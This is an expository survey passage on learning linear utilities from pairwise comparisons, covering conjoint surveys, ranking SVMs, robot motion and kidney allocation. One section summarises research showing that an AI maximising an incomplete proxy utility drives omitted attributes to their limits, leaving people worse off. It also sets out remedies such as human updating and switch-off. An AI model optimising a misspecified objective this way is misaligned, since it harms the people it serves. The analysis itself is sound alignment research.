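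Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia (2005), in *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*, also tested their SVM on simulated choices. They report that it handled noise significantly better than logistic regression and never did worse than any of the three methods they compared it with, including hierarchical Bayes. Toubia and colleagues, who include Evgeniou, summarise the same study less favourably, saying that when the attributes did not interact, the SVM did worse than hierarchical Bayes with partworths constrained to be positive. The two accounts are compatible if the first refers to hierarchical Bayes without that constraint. The constraint expresses the same kind of background knowledge as the assumption that drivers dislike distance, and it seems to have improved hierarchical Bayes considerably.

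*Prediction in Marketing Using the Support Vector Machine* (Cui and Curry, 2005) also compares an SVM with the multinomial logit model, but on a different problem. Cui and Curry explain in the web appendix, *Positioning the Present Study and Two Streams of Existing Research*, that they simulated uncontrolled market data with a single choice per person. Their SVM combines customer and product information, does not assume a weighted sum and produces no individual partworths. Its accuracy therefore doesn't tell us which method is better for conjoint surveys.

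These studies do not isolate the effect of the hinge loss, because the SVMs and the methods they are compared with also differ in how they pool information and in whether they penalise long weight vectors. Toubia and colleagues find that methods with such a penalty tend to outperform those without one when each respondent is analysed separately, so the penalty could explain at least part of the SVM's advantage over logistic regression.

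Toubia and colleagues also describe a method by Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia that uses the logistic loss and pulls everyone's weights towards the average. It beat hierarchical Bayes in six of eight simulated conditions. In a real survey about soft drinks, it did better with 16 questions per person but not significantly differently with 8. Both methods use logit probabilities, so the hinge loss cannot explain the improvement. Toubia and colleagues attribute it to choosing the strength of the pull by cross-validation, whereas in hierarchical Bayes the strength depends partly on prior assumptions. The version of hierarchical Bayes they tested had rather vague prior assumptions and did not require partworths to be positive, so a better-informed version might have done as well.

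### Adding interactions between attributes

If a camera's value is the sum of its partworths, a long zoom adds as much value to a pocket camera as to a large one. If a buyer wants the long zoom only in a large camera, the two attributes *interact*. As with the left and right shoes, the analyst can add the product of two features, which is 1 when a camera has both levels and 0 otherwise. But doing this for every pair of attributes adds many weights to estimate. The five camera attributes form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, which adds 160 features to the original 20.

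The SVM did best against hierarchical Bayes when the simulated preferences contained interactions. Toubia and colleagues report that Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia's SVM consistently outperformed it in these simulations, even with positive partworths. The pooled logistic method of Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia also remained more accurate than hierarchical Bayes when there were many interactions, even with far more weights than answers per person. Both methods penalise long or unusual weight vectors and choose the strength of the penalty from the data, which helps control the many extra weights that interactions add.

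Results on simulated interactions don't show that real buyers' preferences involve strong interactions. López and colleagues tried a kernel version of their pooled SVM, which can represent interactions without listing them. It was less accurate than the linear version in all four simulations, as expected, because they had generated those choices from weighted sums. On the camera survey, the kernel version predicted 61.0 per cent of the test choices, compared with 61.2 per cent for the linear version. On the confidential product, the figures were 54.3 and 61.6 per cent. López and colleagues suspect that the kernel methods overfitted because they had few answers to learn from and many settings to tune.

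## How accurately the true weights can be recovered

Researchers can check a method's weights only on simulated customers, because nobody knows a real customer's true weights. With real customers, they can count how many new choices the method predicts, but it can predict nearly all of them and still get the weights badly wrong. Such errors hardly matter if we only want predictions about similar options, but they do matter if we want to know what a day at home is worth or to score options unlike any in the data. The idea of true weights also assumes that the person has a linear utility and that any answer that disagrees with it is an error.

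### The cone of weights that fit

The weight vectors that fit all of a person's comparisons form a *cone*, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another that fits. For the job seeker who made three choices, the cone contains every weight vector that makes a home day worth between 10,000 and 30,000.

Some of his other preferences follow from these choices alone. Montazery and Wilson (2020) explain in *Scaling-invariant maximum margin preference learning* that every weight vector in the cone ranks A at least as high as B exactly when A − B is a sum of non-negative multiples of the recorded difference vectors. For example, he should give up a home day for 40,000, because (4, −1) = 1.5×(3, −1) + 0.5×(−1, 1). His choices don't settle whether he would give one up for 20,000, because (2, −1) = 0.5×(3, −1) − 0.5×(−1, 1) needs a negative multiple.

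If two features always change together, the cone stays wide however many answers we collect. Suppose a woman compares flats by area (in units of 20 square metres), number of rooms and monthly rent (in units of 100), and each extra room always comes with 20 more square metres. Every difference vector then has the form (k, k, r), so her choices depend only on the sum of the first two weights and on the third. The weights (2, 0, −1), (1, 1, −1) and (0, 2, −1) therefore predict the same choice between any two of these flats. But an extra room with no extra area is worth nothing under the first weights, 100 a month under the second and 200 under the third.

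An SVM gives area and rooms equal weights here because its weight vector is a sum of difference vectors. Her choices don't support this equal split. If a few flats break the pattern, the split depends on the few comparisons that include them. A feature that rarely varies causes a similar problem. If only one of 50 comparisons is between flats on different floors, at most one answer limits the weight on floor level.

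### How the units affect the weights

The cone contains the same utilities in any units, but the SVM picks the shortest weight vector with w·d ≥ 1, and which vector is shortest depends on the units. Suppose a job seeker has made one choice, taking an offer that pays 10,000 more and allows two more days working from home than the alternative. We then ask whether she would give up one day at home for another 10,000 in salary.

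| | Salary in units of 10,000 | Salary in units of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector of her choice | (1, 2) | (10, 2) |
| SVM weights | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.096, 0.019) |
| The new change | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Effect on her utility | −0.2 | +0.94 |
| Value of a home day | 20,000 | 200 |

The SVM predicts that she would refuse the change in the first case and accept it in the second. Changing the salary unit by a factor of 10 reduces the value of a home day by a factor of 100. The salary entry in the difference vector becomes ten times as large, so the weight of a salary unit relative to a home day also becomes ten times as large, and each 10,000 now contains ten such units. Her choice was obvious and contained no information about the trade-off, so both values of a home day come entirely from the method.

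Wilson and Montazery (2016), in *Preference Inference Through Rescaling Preference Learning*, prove that the choice of units makes no difference exactly when one of the weight vectors with w·d ≥ 1 has the smallest absolute weight among them on every feature. The man's three choices meet this condition because (1, 2) has the smallest value those choices allow for each weight, so the SVM's estimate for his home day is 20,000 whatever units are used.

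A single obvious choice can upset this. In Wilson and Montazery's example, the difference vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2) give the weights (1, 1) whatever units the features are measured in. Adding (0.2, 0.2), a small improvement in both features, requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 5. The SVM's weights, converted back to the original units, then range from (3, 2) to (2, 3) depending on the units chosen for the features.

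Analysts usually rescale every feature to the same range, such as 0 to 1. But the scaling depends on which options are in the data, so one job offer with a very high salary shrinks the differences between all the other salaries. Wilson and Montazery propose a more cautious rule, which accepts a preference for A over B only if the SVM ranks A higher for every choice of units.

The rule was tested on 13 users of Carma, a ridesharing service, with 24 to 134 comparisons per user and seven features per ride. Montazery and Wilson later added 10 people who had compared cars. They drew 1,000 random pairs of options for each person and counted how many pairs each rule could decide. They also drew 100 random options and counted how many were ranked first by at least one of the weight vectors the rule allows.

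| A must rank higher under | Rides: pairs decided | Cars: pairs decided | Rides: possibly best | Cars: possibly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every weight vector in the cone | 8% | 12% | 28 | 17 |
| the SVM's weights in any units | 59% | 53% | 4 | 5 |
| the SVM's weights in any units, with comparisons also rescaled | 16% | 22% | 17 | 13 |

The cautious rule leaves 41 per cent of the ride pairs and 47 per cent of the car pairs undecided, while the ordinary SVM decides almost all of them. The third row also takes into account the length of the difference vectors. This length can change the SVM's weights, as it did when (−2, 2) replaced (−1, 1) in the man's choices.

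Only 8 per cent of the ride preferences follow from the users' answers and the assumption of a linear utility. Most of the 59 per cent therefore depend on the maximum-margin rule, even though they don't depend on the units. Montazery and Wilson also deleted some comparisons to make the rest consistent, and they didn't check whether people agreed with the preferences that came from the rules.

### Learning from comparisons that others chose

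In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study how many comparisons a learner needs to predict new answers and how many it needs to recover the weights. They assume the features lie between 0 and 1 and the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The pairs come at random from a distribution the learner neither knows nor controls. A person prefers A to B with probability F(w·(A − B)), where F never decreases and F(0) = ½. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function. If people make no errors, F jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

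A goal is efficiently learnable if the number of comparisons required grows at most polynomially with m, 1/ε and 1/δ, where m is the number of features, ε is the error we accept, and δ is the probability of exceeding it. That number of comparisons must be enough for every distribution of pairs.

Without noise, prediction is efficiently learnable, and the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to m/ε. Ge and colleagues prove this by noting that the problem is the same as learning a separating plane, for which the answer was already known. The result holds because bad weights soon contradict some answer. A weight vector that mispredicts more than 5 per cent of comparisons has at most a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, about 1 in 28,500, of fitting 200 random ones. There are infinitely many weight vectors, but the number of ways they can split n difference vectors into positive and negative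 grows only like a power of n, while the chance that a bad weight vector fits all n comparisons shrinks exponentially. With enough comparisons, every weight vector that fits them all is very likely to predict well, including the one an SVM returns.

When answers are noisy and F is continuous at zero, as in the Bradley–Terry model, prediction is no longer efficiently learnable for every distribution. In the proof, the learner sees only pairs that are almost tied. If the utility gap is 0.01, the person picks the better option 50.25 per cent of the time. It takes roughly 160,000 answers to tell this from a coin toss, and smaller gaps take even more. However, someone who gets the worse of two nearly equal options loses very little. Ge and colleagues also show that prediction becomes efficiently learnable again if the features are spread out enough to make near-ties rare.

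The true weights cannot always be recovered, even without noise. Suppose one option in every pair is better on all features. Since no weight is negative, that option is always preferred, so the answers contain no information about the weights. With two features, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit every answer, and no estimate can be close to both. A learner could therefore predict such comparisons perfectly without learning how the features trade off.

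The proof uses only one bad distribution, so recovering the weights from given comparisons may still be possible under other distributions. For example, if the difference vectors point in all directions equally often, a weight vector at an angle of θ degrees to the true one mispredicts a fraction θ/180 of the comparisons. An error rate of 5 per cent then corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees. In this case, learning to predict accurately also means learning the right trade-off rates.

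Surprisingly, noise can make the weights easier to recover. If one offer is better in every respect and a person still picks it only 73 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the utility gap is 1. Error-free answers to the same question would show only that the gap is positive. Ge and colleagues build on a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for weights fitted by maximum likelihood under this model. With high probability, the distance from the estimate to the true weights is at most

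K × √((m + log(1/δ)) / (λn)),

where n is the number of comparisons and K is a constant. To find λ, we average (u·d)² over the comparisons for each direction u of length 1, and take the smallest of these averages. In the example of the flats, u·d is always zero when u points towards more area and fewer rooms, so λ = 0 and there is no guarantee. If λ is 100 times smaller, we need 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

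This advantage of noise depends on the model being right. Someone who picks an offer that is worse in every respect has probably misread the question, and how often this happens may depend more on how attentive people are than on how much they value a home day.

### Choosing the questions

A learner that picks its own questions can avoid uninformative pairs. Suppose the man values a home day at 17,000, but we know only that the value lies between 10,000 and 30,000. We can ask him to choose between (6, 1) and (4, 2), which would tie if a home day were worth 20,000. He prefers (6, 1), so the range shrinks to between 10,000 and 20,000. Three more questions, with ties at 15,000, 17,500 and 16,250, narrow it to between 16,250 and 17,500. Each answer halves the range, so four error-free answers reduce its width from 20,000 to 1,250. It would take about 30 questions with ties at random points in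 the original range to narrow it as far on average.

Ge and colleagues extend this procedure to m features. Because the weights add up to 1, the possible weight vectors form a region with m − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three features. Their algorithm halves the region along one axis until it is narrow enough, then moves to the next axis. The true weights end up in a small box whose centre is within ε of them. If every answer is correct, the number of questions grows in proportion to m log(√m/ε), so each extra decimal place of accuracy requires only a few more questions per feature. However, the algorithm has to invent the options it asks about, and there may be no real flat or job with the required features.

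If answers are noisy, the algorithm repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the two options must be nearly tied, so the true weights lie close to the dividing plane and the algorithm can stop searching along that axis. With two features, ε = 0.1 and logistic noise, the formula requires about 19,000 repetitions to be 95 per cent sure of one result. The number is so high partly because the utility gap can't exceed 1 in the model, so even the best option is chosen over the worst only 73 per cent of the time. Real respondents may also remember their first answer or, on some moral questions, change their minds.

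Ge and colleagues claim that the total number of questions under logistic noise grows in proportion to √m/ε, and that choosing questions therefore does much better than the bound for given comparisons. This doesn't follow from their theorem. For small x, the logistic function F(x) exceeds ½ by only about x/4, so the number of repetitions per question grows in proportion to m/ε². The total is still polynomial, but it isn't smaller than the bound for given comparisons when λ is reasonably large. The advantage of choosing questions is that the learner doesn't depend on being given informative pairs.

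### Questionnaires that tolerate wrong answers

If we don't repeat questions, a single error can make the search miss the true value. Suppose the man makes a mistake on the first question and chooses (4, 2). The range becomes 20,000 to 30,000, which excludes his true value of 17,000. He answers the next three questions correctly, and the search ends with a range of 20,000 to 21,250. This range is as narrow as before, so we can't tell from the result that he made a mistake. An error on the last question would have left the final range much closer to 17,000.

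The *polyhedral method*, which Toubia, Hauser and Simester published in 2004 for consumer surveys, has the same weakness. As Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues describe in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, the method keeps track of the region of non-negative weights that fit all the answers so far and takes a central point of the region as its estimate. It then looks for products that are equally attractive under this estimate, so that the answer will cut the region across its longest axis. A wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights from the region. In a simulation with 500 respondents, the method's estimates stopped improving after a few questions.

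Abernethy and colleagues keep the idea of asking about equally attractive products but let the weights disagree with some answers. After n questions, their estimate minimises

Σ (1 − w·dᵢ)² + (1/n)‖w‖².

They then choose the next question along the direction in which this sum changes least, because the earlier answers constrain the weights least there. The squared loss also penalises gaps above 1, unlike the hinge loss of an SVM. Their approach needs a loss function with a second derivative, so it doesn't work with the hinge loss, which has a kink.

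Further simulations compared the two adaptive questionnaires, with the weights fitted by hierarchical Bayes among other methods. With hierarchical Bayes, the robust questionnaire's estimates were 11.9 per cent better than the polyhedral questionnaire's when answers were very noisy, and 2.9 per cent better when answers were more accurate. Both adaptive questionnaires beat two kinds of fixed questionnaire when answers were fairly accurate. With very noisy answers, the robust questionnaire beat both fixed ones in only three of six comparisons.

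Abernethy and colleagues also randomly assigned 500 people to the four questionnaires, which asked about cameras with the same five attributes as in López and colleagues' survey. The robust questionnaire predicted best on 8 of 12 measures and was never significantly worse than any of the others. The experiment tested only prediction, because the respondents' true weights are unknown.

Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, use a large margin and slack to choose the questions. Their program looks for two weight vectors that fit the earlier answers well, and an option for each vector that beats the other option by a large margin under that vector. The person then compares the two options, and the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining weights. They tested this on simulated users and measured how much utility each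 user lost by accepting the final recommendation. A program can do well on this measure with inaccurate weights, as long as those weights rank a good option first.

### When more answers correct the SVM

Without noise, an SVM's weight vector approaches the true direction as the number of comparisons grows, if the difference vectors cover all directions, because the cone of weight vectors consistent with the comparisons then shrinks towards the true weights. With noise, whether the weight vector approaches the true direction depends on how the difference vectors are distributed.

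Suppose the man values a home day at 15,000, with true weights (1, 1.5), and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. We ask him two questions thousands of times each, with difference vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 1). The true utility gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, so he picks the better option 82 per cent of the time on the first question and 62 per cent on the second. Whenever he picks one option more than half the time, the average hinge loss is smallest when the fitted gap in that option's favour is 1. The SVM therefore sets both gaps to 1 and returns (1, 2), which implies that a home day is worth 20,000. It would return the same weights for any true value between 10,000 and 30,000, no matter how often we repeated the questions.

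Logistic regression recovers the gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, and from them the weights (1, 1.5). If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, logistic regression's estimates converge to the true weights for any set of questions whose difference vectors cover every dimension. Abernethy and colleagues cite the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 result that the errors in these estimates are approximately normally distributed when there are many answers. Analysts can use this result to calculate a margin of error for each weight, which a standard SVM doesn't provide.

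The SVM finds the true direction when the difference vectors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. For any weight vector w, the average of w·d over difference vectors d with the same true utility gap is that gap times a constant that depends on w but not on the gap. The individual values vary around this average, and because the hinge loss is convex, the variation can only increase the average loss. The true weights, multiplied by the same constant, give the same averages without the variation, so no other direction can do better. The penalty on long weight vectors matters less as comparisons accumulate. The argument holds for any noise that depends only on the true utility gap and makes the better option the more likely choice.

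The same argument works for the logistic loss, so with such features both methods find the right trade-off rates even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But features that are either 0 or 1, as in most consumer surveys, don't follow a normal distribution. With these features, logistic regression has the advantage if people make more errors when options are close, in the way the model assumes. If the man instead gave the wrong answer one time in ten, however large the gap, both of his questions would have majorities of 90 per cent, so logistic regression would infer equal gaps and, like the SVM, value his home day at 20,000.

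## Maximising a learned utility in robot motion

A robot can use a learned utility to create new behaviour by searching for the motion with the highest score, whereas a market researcher or a search engineer uses one to rank options that already exist. Errors in the weights matter more for the robot, because its search may end far from any motion the person has compared.

### Teaching a robot by ranking what it does

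Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, trained a ranking SVM on comparisons of robot behaviour. A *policy* is a rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against the earlier ones. The SVM fits a utility to the expert's ranking, and the robot uses this utility to search for the next policy to demonstrate. The expert doesn't need to know how to do the task.

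Each feature is the fraction of time the robot spends in one of fewer than 1,000 states, which a program forms by grouping similar combinations of sensor and motor values from the robot's log. The SVM is a standard linear one with hinge loss and C = 1. Akrour and colleagues also tried using the settings of the robot's neural network as features, but the SVM learned very little because it is hard to predict the robot's behaviour from these settings.

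An SVM gives zero weight to any state that no policy has visited. Suppose a robot should move along a corridor with five positions, and each position has a feature that records whether the robot visited it. If the expert prefers a policy that reaches position 3 to one that stays at position 1, the difference vector is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the weights are (0, ½, ½, 0, 0). A policy that reaches position 5 scores no higher than one that stops at 3. Akrour and colleagues therefore add a bonus for policies that differ from earlier ones. Once the robot has tried position 5, the SVM can give that position a positive weight based on the expert's next answer.

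They tested the method in a simulator, with a scripted expert. In one task, a robot had to cross a maze using infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so it could not tell apart places far from the walls. The script ranked policies higher if they came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after demonstrating an average of 39 policies over 41 runs, which give up to 741 comparisons. When the search used the script's rankings directly, without a learned utility, the robot needed 140 policies. In another task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned utility made the search about ten times faster.

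A real person would probably need more demonstrations than a script, because people can get tired or change their standards. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested a related method both in simulation and on a physical robot.

### Learning how a car should drive

Roboticists usually call the utility of a trajectory its *reward*. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) learned a reward function from people's choices between two trajectories of a simulated car. They modelled the reward as a linear function of the trajectory's features, according to *APReL* (2021), a paper about a software library for such methods.

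Sadigh and colleagues used a program that keeps a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors, rather than an SVM. Each answer makes the vectors that disagree with it less probable. The distribution is *log-concave*, meaning its negative logarithm is a convex function of the weights. This function plays the same role as a convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss. The program also designs its own questions, choosing two trajectories that the car could physically drive and whose comparison should rule out as many weights as possible. In simulations, its estimates approached the desired reward faster than those of methods that didn't choose or design their questions. The method was then tried with people.

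*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) lists seven features for this kind of task, three of which measure the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its distance from other cars and its speed. The researchers built their questions from trajectories that were each optimal for some set of weights. They first had to discard the weights that gave the car an incentive to crash.

### Why a weighted sum has no peak

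Under a linear utility, moving the features in the direction of the weight vector always raises the score, so there is no best option without limits on the features. If each feature has its own limits, the best option puts every feature with a positive weight at its maximum and every feature with a negative weight at its minimum.

If a passenger compares two drives that differ only in speed and prefers 50 km/h to 30, the learned weight on speed is positive. A car that maximises this utility will drive as fast as it can, even though the passenger has never compared speeds above 50. Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, learn a utility from comparisons and use it to tune machine-learning programs. They want the compared options to cover the range of possible results, because the utility may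 be unreliable for options far from its training data.

When several features share a limit, maximising a linear utility leads to *corner solutions*. Suppose a cleaning robot has ten minutes to divide between a kitchen and a hall. With weights of (1.01, 1), it spends all ten in the kitchen, and with (1, 1.01), it spends all ten in the hall. Equal weights make every division equally good. No weights make five minutes in each room the only best choice, even if that is what the owner wants.

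A designer can avoid some of these extremes by choosing features that have a peak. The lane feature in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* is highest at the centre of the lane, so a positive weight keeps the car there. But the designer chose the position of this peak, and the comparisons can only determine the feature's weight. The speed feature has no peak, so only other features or the car's physical limits can stop the car from driving faster.

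The features that Akrour and colleagues used have a similar effect. They are fractions of time, so the utility is the average of a score for each moment. The best policy therefore reaches the highest-scoring state as quickly as possible and stays there. This works well for reaching the end of a maze, but would work poorly for learning a dance.

### Ideal points

Kingston and Egerstedt wanted a utility with a peak whose position could be learned from comparisons. Kingston and Egerstedt, in *Motion Preference Learning*, assume that a person has an *ideal point* c and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If she prefers x₁ to x₂, then

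‖x₁ − c‖² < ‖x₂ − c‖².

Expanding both sides gives a term ‖c‖² on each, which cancels. Rearranging the rest gives

2(x₁ − x₂)·c > ‖x₁‖² − ‖x₂‖².

The unknown c appears only in a weighted sum, so each comparison again places it on one side of a plane. This plane lies halfway between the two options and usually doesn't pass through the origin.

If the passenger prefers 50 km/h to 30, then 40c > 2,500 − 900, so her ideal speed c is above 40 km/h. If she also prefers 60 km/h to 90, her ideal speed is below 75 km/h. A utility that is linear in speed cannot fit both choices, because the first requires a positive weight on speed and the second a negative one.

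Any ideal speed between 40 and 75 fits the answers. Kingston and Egerstedt choose the point farthest from the nearest limit, which is 57.5. When the answers conflict, Kingston and Egerstedt choose the point that minimises the largest violation. Linear programming can find the point in both cases. A kernel SVM can also produce a utility with a peak, but finding that peak is generally not a convex problem.

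An earlier paper by Kingston and Egerstedt, *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders*, gives a simpler method that handles one answer at a time. If the current estimate of c is on the wrong side of the new plane, the program moves it straight to the plane. Otherwise the program doesn't change it. Starting from 30 km/h, the passenger's first answer moves the estimate to 40, and the second leaves it at 40. Kingston and Egerstedt prove that the estimate converges to the true ideal point if the answers are consistent and the pairs are drawn at random from options that include some near the ideal.

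The ideal-point utility is a linear utility with one extra feature, ‖x‖², whose weight is fixed at −1/2, because

−½‖x − c‖² = c·x − ½‖x‖² − ½‖c‖²

and the last term is the same for every option. It is also as sensitive to units as the SVM. Being 10 km/h from the ideal speed counts as much as being 10 metres from the ideal distance to the next car, and measuring the distance in centimetres would make it dominate the comparison.

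In the motion experiment, 25 people watched a recording of a person dancing the bhangra and judged which of two computer-animated amoebas moved more like the dancer. There were 12 amoeba motions and 20 comparisons. Kingston and Egerstedt turned each motion into a blurred video and used its pixels as features. They found that the ideal points that fitted every comparison formed an unbounded region, so they looked for the best direction instead of a point. The best direction was to move as much like amoeba 7, and as little like amoeba 2, as possible.

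Finding this direction is equivalent to training a ranking SVM without slack after scaling every difference vector to length 1. For the job seeker who made three choices, this version estimates the value of a home day at about 16,200. The estimate stays the same if he chooses (3, 4) instead of (4, 3) over (5, 2), a change that lowered the ordinary SVM's estimate.

With so many pixels and only 12 videos, a perfect fit was almost certain unless the preferences formed a cycle, so it is weak evidence for Kingston and Egerstedt's view that ideal points suited the experiment. Without a cycle, some weighted sum of the pixels could also fit the answers, and moving the ideal point ever farther in the direction of those weights would never contradict an answer. We can therefore learn little about how people judge dancing from the lack of an outer limit on the ideal point. Kingston and Egerstedt don't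 report showing people a new motion built from the result.

### Compromises that can never win

Suppose switching rooms takes the cleaning robot time, so it can clean 10 square metres of the kitchen, 10 of the hall, or 4 of each. The options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights are non-negative and not both zero, (4, 4) can never score highest, for the same reason that the route planner could never suggest its 16-minute route with 7 turns. The average of the other two options, (5, 5), is better in both rooms, so at least one of them always scores higher than (4, 4). If the robot could clean 6 square metres in each room, that option would score highest whenever each weight was less than 1.5 times the other.

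An owner who prefers (4, 4) to both extremes produces the difference vectors (−6, 4) and (4, −6). If we allow negative weights, the SVM returns the weights (−0.5, −0.5), which correctly rank the compromise, with a score of −4, above the extremes, which score −5. But a robot that maximises this utility will clean nothing, since (0, 0) scores 0. If we require non-negative weights, the SVM returns the weights (0, 0), which give every option the same score.

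Different features can solve this problem. If each feature is the square root of the area cleaned, equal weights give the compromise a score of 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme about 3.2. The utility is still a weighted sum, but the first square metre cleaned in a room now adds more to it than the tenth.

### When the utility leaves something out

A learned utility may also lack a feature that the person cares about. If the careful drivers in a set of recordings also keep to the speed limit, a utility based only on speed can still predict people's choices well. But a program that maximises this utility may produce driving that keeps to the speed limit and is careless in other ways.

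*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. It describes the world by L attributes and assumes that more of each is always better for the person. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and each has a lower limit. The robot's utility depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The robot gradually changes the world until this utility approaches its maximum.

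In one example, a website recommends content, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers measure only the first two.

Suppose the attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the true utility is 16, and cannot fall below zero. As the program raises the two measured attributes equally, the true utility climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). The program continues because the learned utility can still increase. It ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the true utility is 14.1, less than at the start.

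Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one it measures.

This alone doesn't mean the person ends up worse off. Suppose she values x and y equally, so her utility is x + y, and the robot maximises only x. The table shows two ways a higher x could reduce y.

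| x | y if each unit of x costs one unit of y | Her utility | y if x costs more and more (y = 10 − x²/10) | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| 100 | −90 | 10 | −990 | −890 |

She loses nothing if the exchange rate is constant, but if each further exchange takes more y, she gains at first and then loses without limit, as long as y can keep falling.

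Their main theorem states a general condition on the set of feasible states that give the person at least a certain level of utility. If this set is closed and bounded for every level, maximising any incomplete utility eventually takes her below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the second case of the table, the set is bounded because extreme values of x require giving up more than they are worth to her. In the first case, it extends forever in both directions.

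The theorem holds no matter how well we estimate the weights of the included attributes, so collecting more comparisons of those attributes cannot prevent the loss. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of a reward function to someone drafting a contract, who must also turn broad goals into workable terms. Developers who train language models to maximise a learned reward face a similar problem.

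Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is for the robot to keep every attribute omitted from its utility at its present value. Any gain in its utility is then also a gain for the person, provided the utility values the included attributes as she does. But the robot would have to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed for it.

The other is for the person to update the robot's utility regularly. At each step, she includes the attributes that currently bring her the most utility per unit of resources. On the website, these are initially revenue and engagement, because their values are lowest. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable and she should stop the program. This works only if the program is slow enough for her to react, uses any resources it frees by reducing an omitted attribute to increase a measured one, and lets her change its utility or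 switch it off. If the program could waste resources, the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if further assumptions about diminishing returns hold. At each step, the utility includes only the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resources, and the robot keeps the others fixed.

The method of Akrour and colleagues already includes some of this interaction, since the expert judges each new policy before the next search. If a policy scores well but looks bad to her, her judgment can correct the weights. But if she dislikes something the features don't record, changing the weights can't represent her objection directly.

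### Configuring computers and planning routes

In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) learn a linear utility from comparisons and then give it to a solver, a program that searches for the best feasible solution. They fit the weights with the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model. One task was to configure a computer from seven kinds of component, taking price into account. The other was to plan a route through some of ten cities, balancing distance, travel time, fuel consumption, how well the driver knew the roads and penalties for skipping cities.

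For each task, 20 simulated users answered 100 questions. Defresne and colleagues measured *regret*, the percentage of the best possible utility that the user lost by accepting the solver's solution. They counted a user as satisfied if she was indifferent between that solution and her true optimum. They compared their method with Teso and colleagues' large-margin method, which can't handle the numerical features of the routing task, and with the Choice Perceptron, which adds a multiple of the difference vector to the weights after every answer.

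| Task | Method | Regret | Questions needed for regret below 10% | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Large margin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% |
| Computers | Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
| Computers | Defresne and colleagues | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Routes | Choice Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |
| Routes | Defresne and colleagues | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |

The methods in the table also choose their questions differently, so the table doesn't show whether the logistic loss is better than a large margin. When Defresne and colleagues kept the Choice Perceptron's questions and changed only the weight update, the logistic loss reduced regret on the routes from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent but raised it on the computers from 6.6 to 8.2 per cent. When they used their own questions, the logistic loss reduced regret on both tasks.

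The simulated users may also have been easier to satisfy than real people. Their true utilities were weighted sums of the same features the program used, so none of them cared about an omitted feature or wanted a compromise that no weights could select. For the routes, Defresne and colleagues drew the users' weights from a distribution in which all five goals matter almost equally, so the users' tastes hardly differed.

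## Whether moral judgements in kidney allocation are weighted sums

Defresne and colleagues gave the simulated users in their tests linear utilities. To learn whether people's moral preferences have this form, researchers have asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Real committees face similar choices because far more patients need a kidney than there are donors.

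### Eight patients described by three features

In a *kidney exchange*, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and a computer program looks for the best set of swaps. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's moral views to choose between sets of swaps that help equally many patients. They first asked 100 people which patient characteristics a policy should and should not take into account. They kept the three that respondents most often wanted to include (age, behaviour that affects health, and general health) and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

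These values define eight different patients, who form 28 pairs. Another 289 people each judged every pair, which gave 8,092 comparisons. Freedman and colleagues pooled all the answers and fitted the Bradley–Terry model, so the loss was logistic. They fitted one version in which each patient had a separate score, and another in which the logarithm of a patient's score was a weighted sum of the three features.

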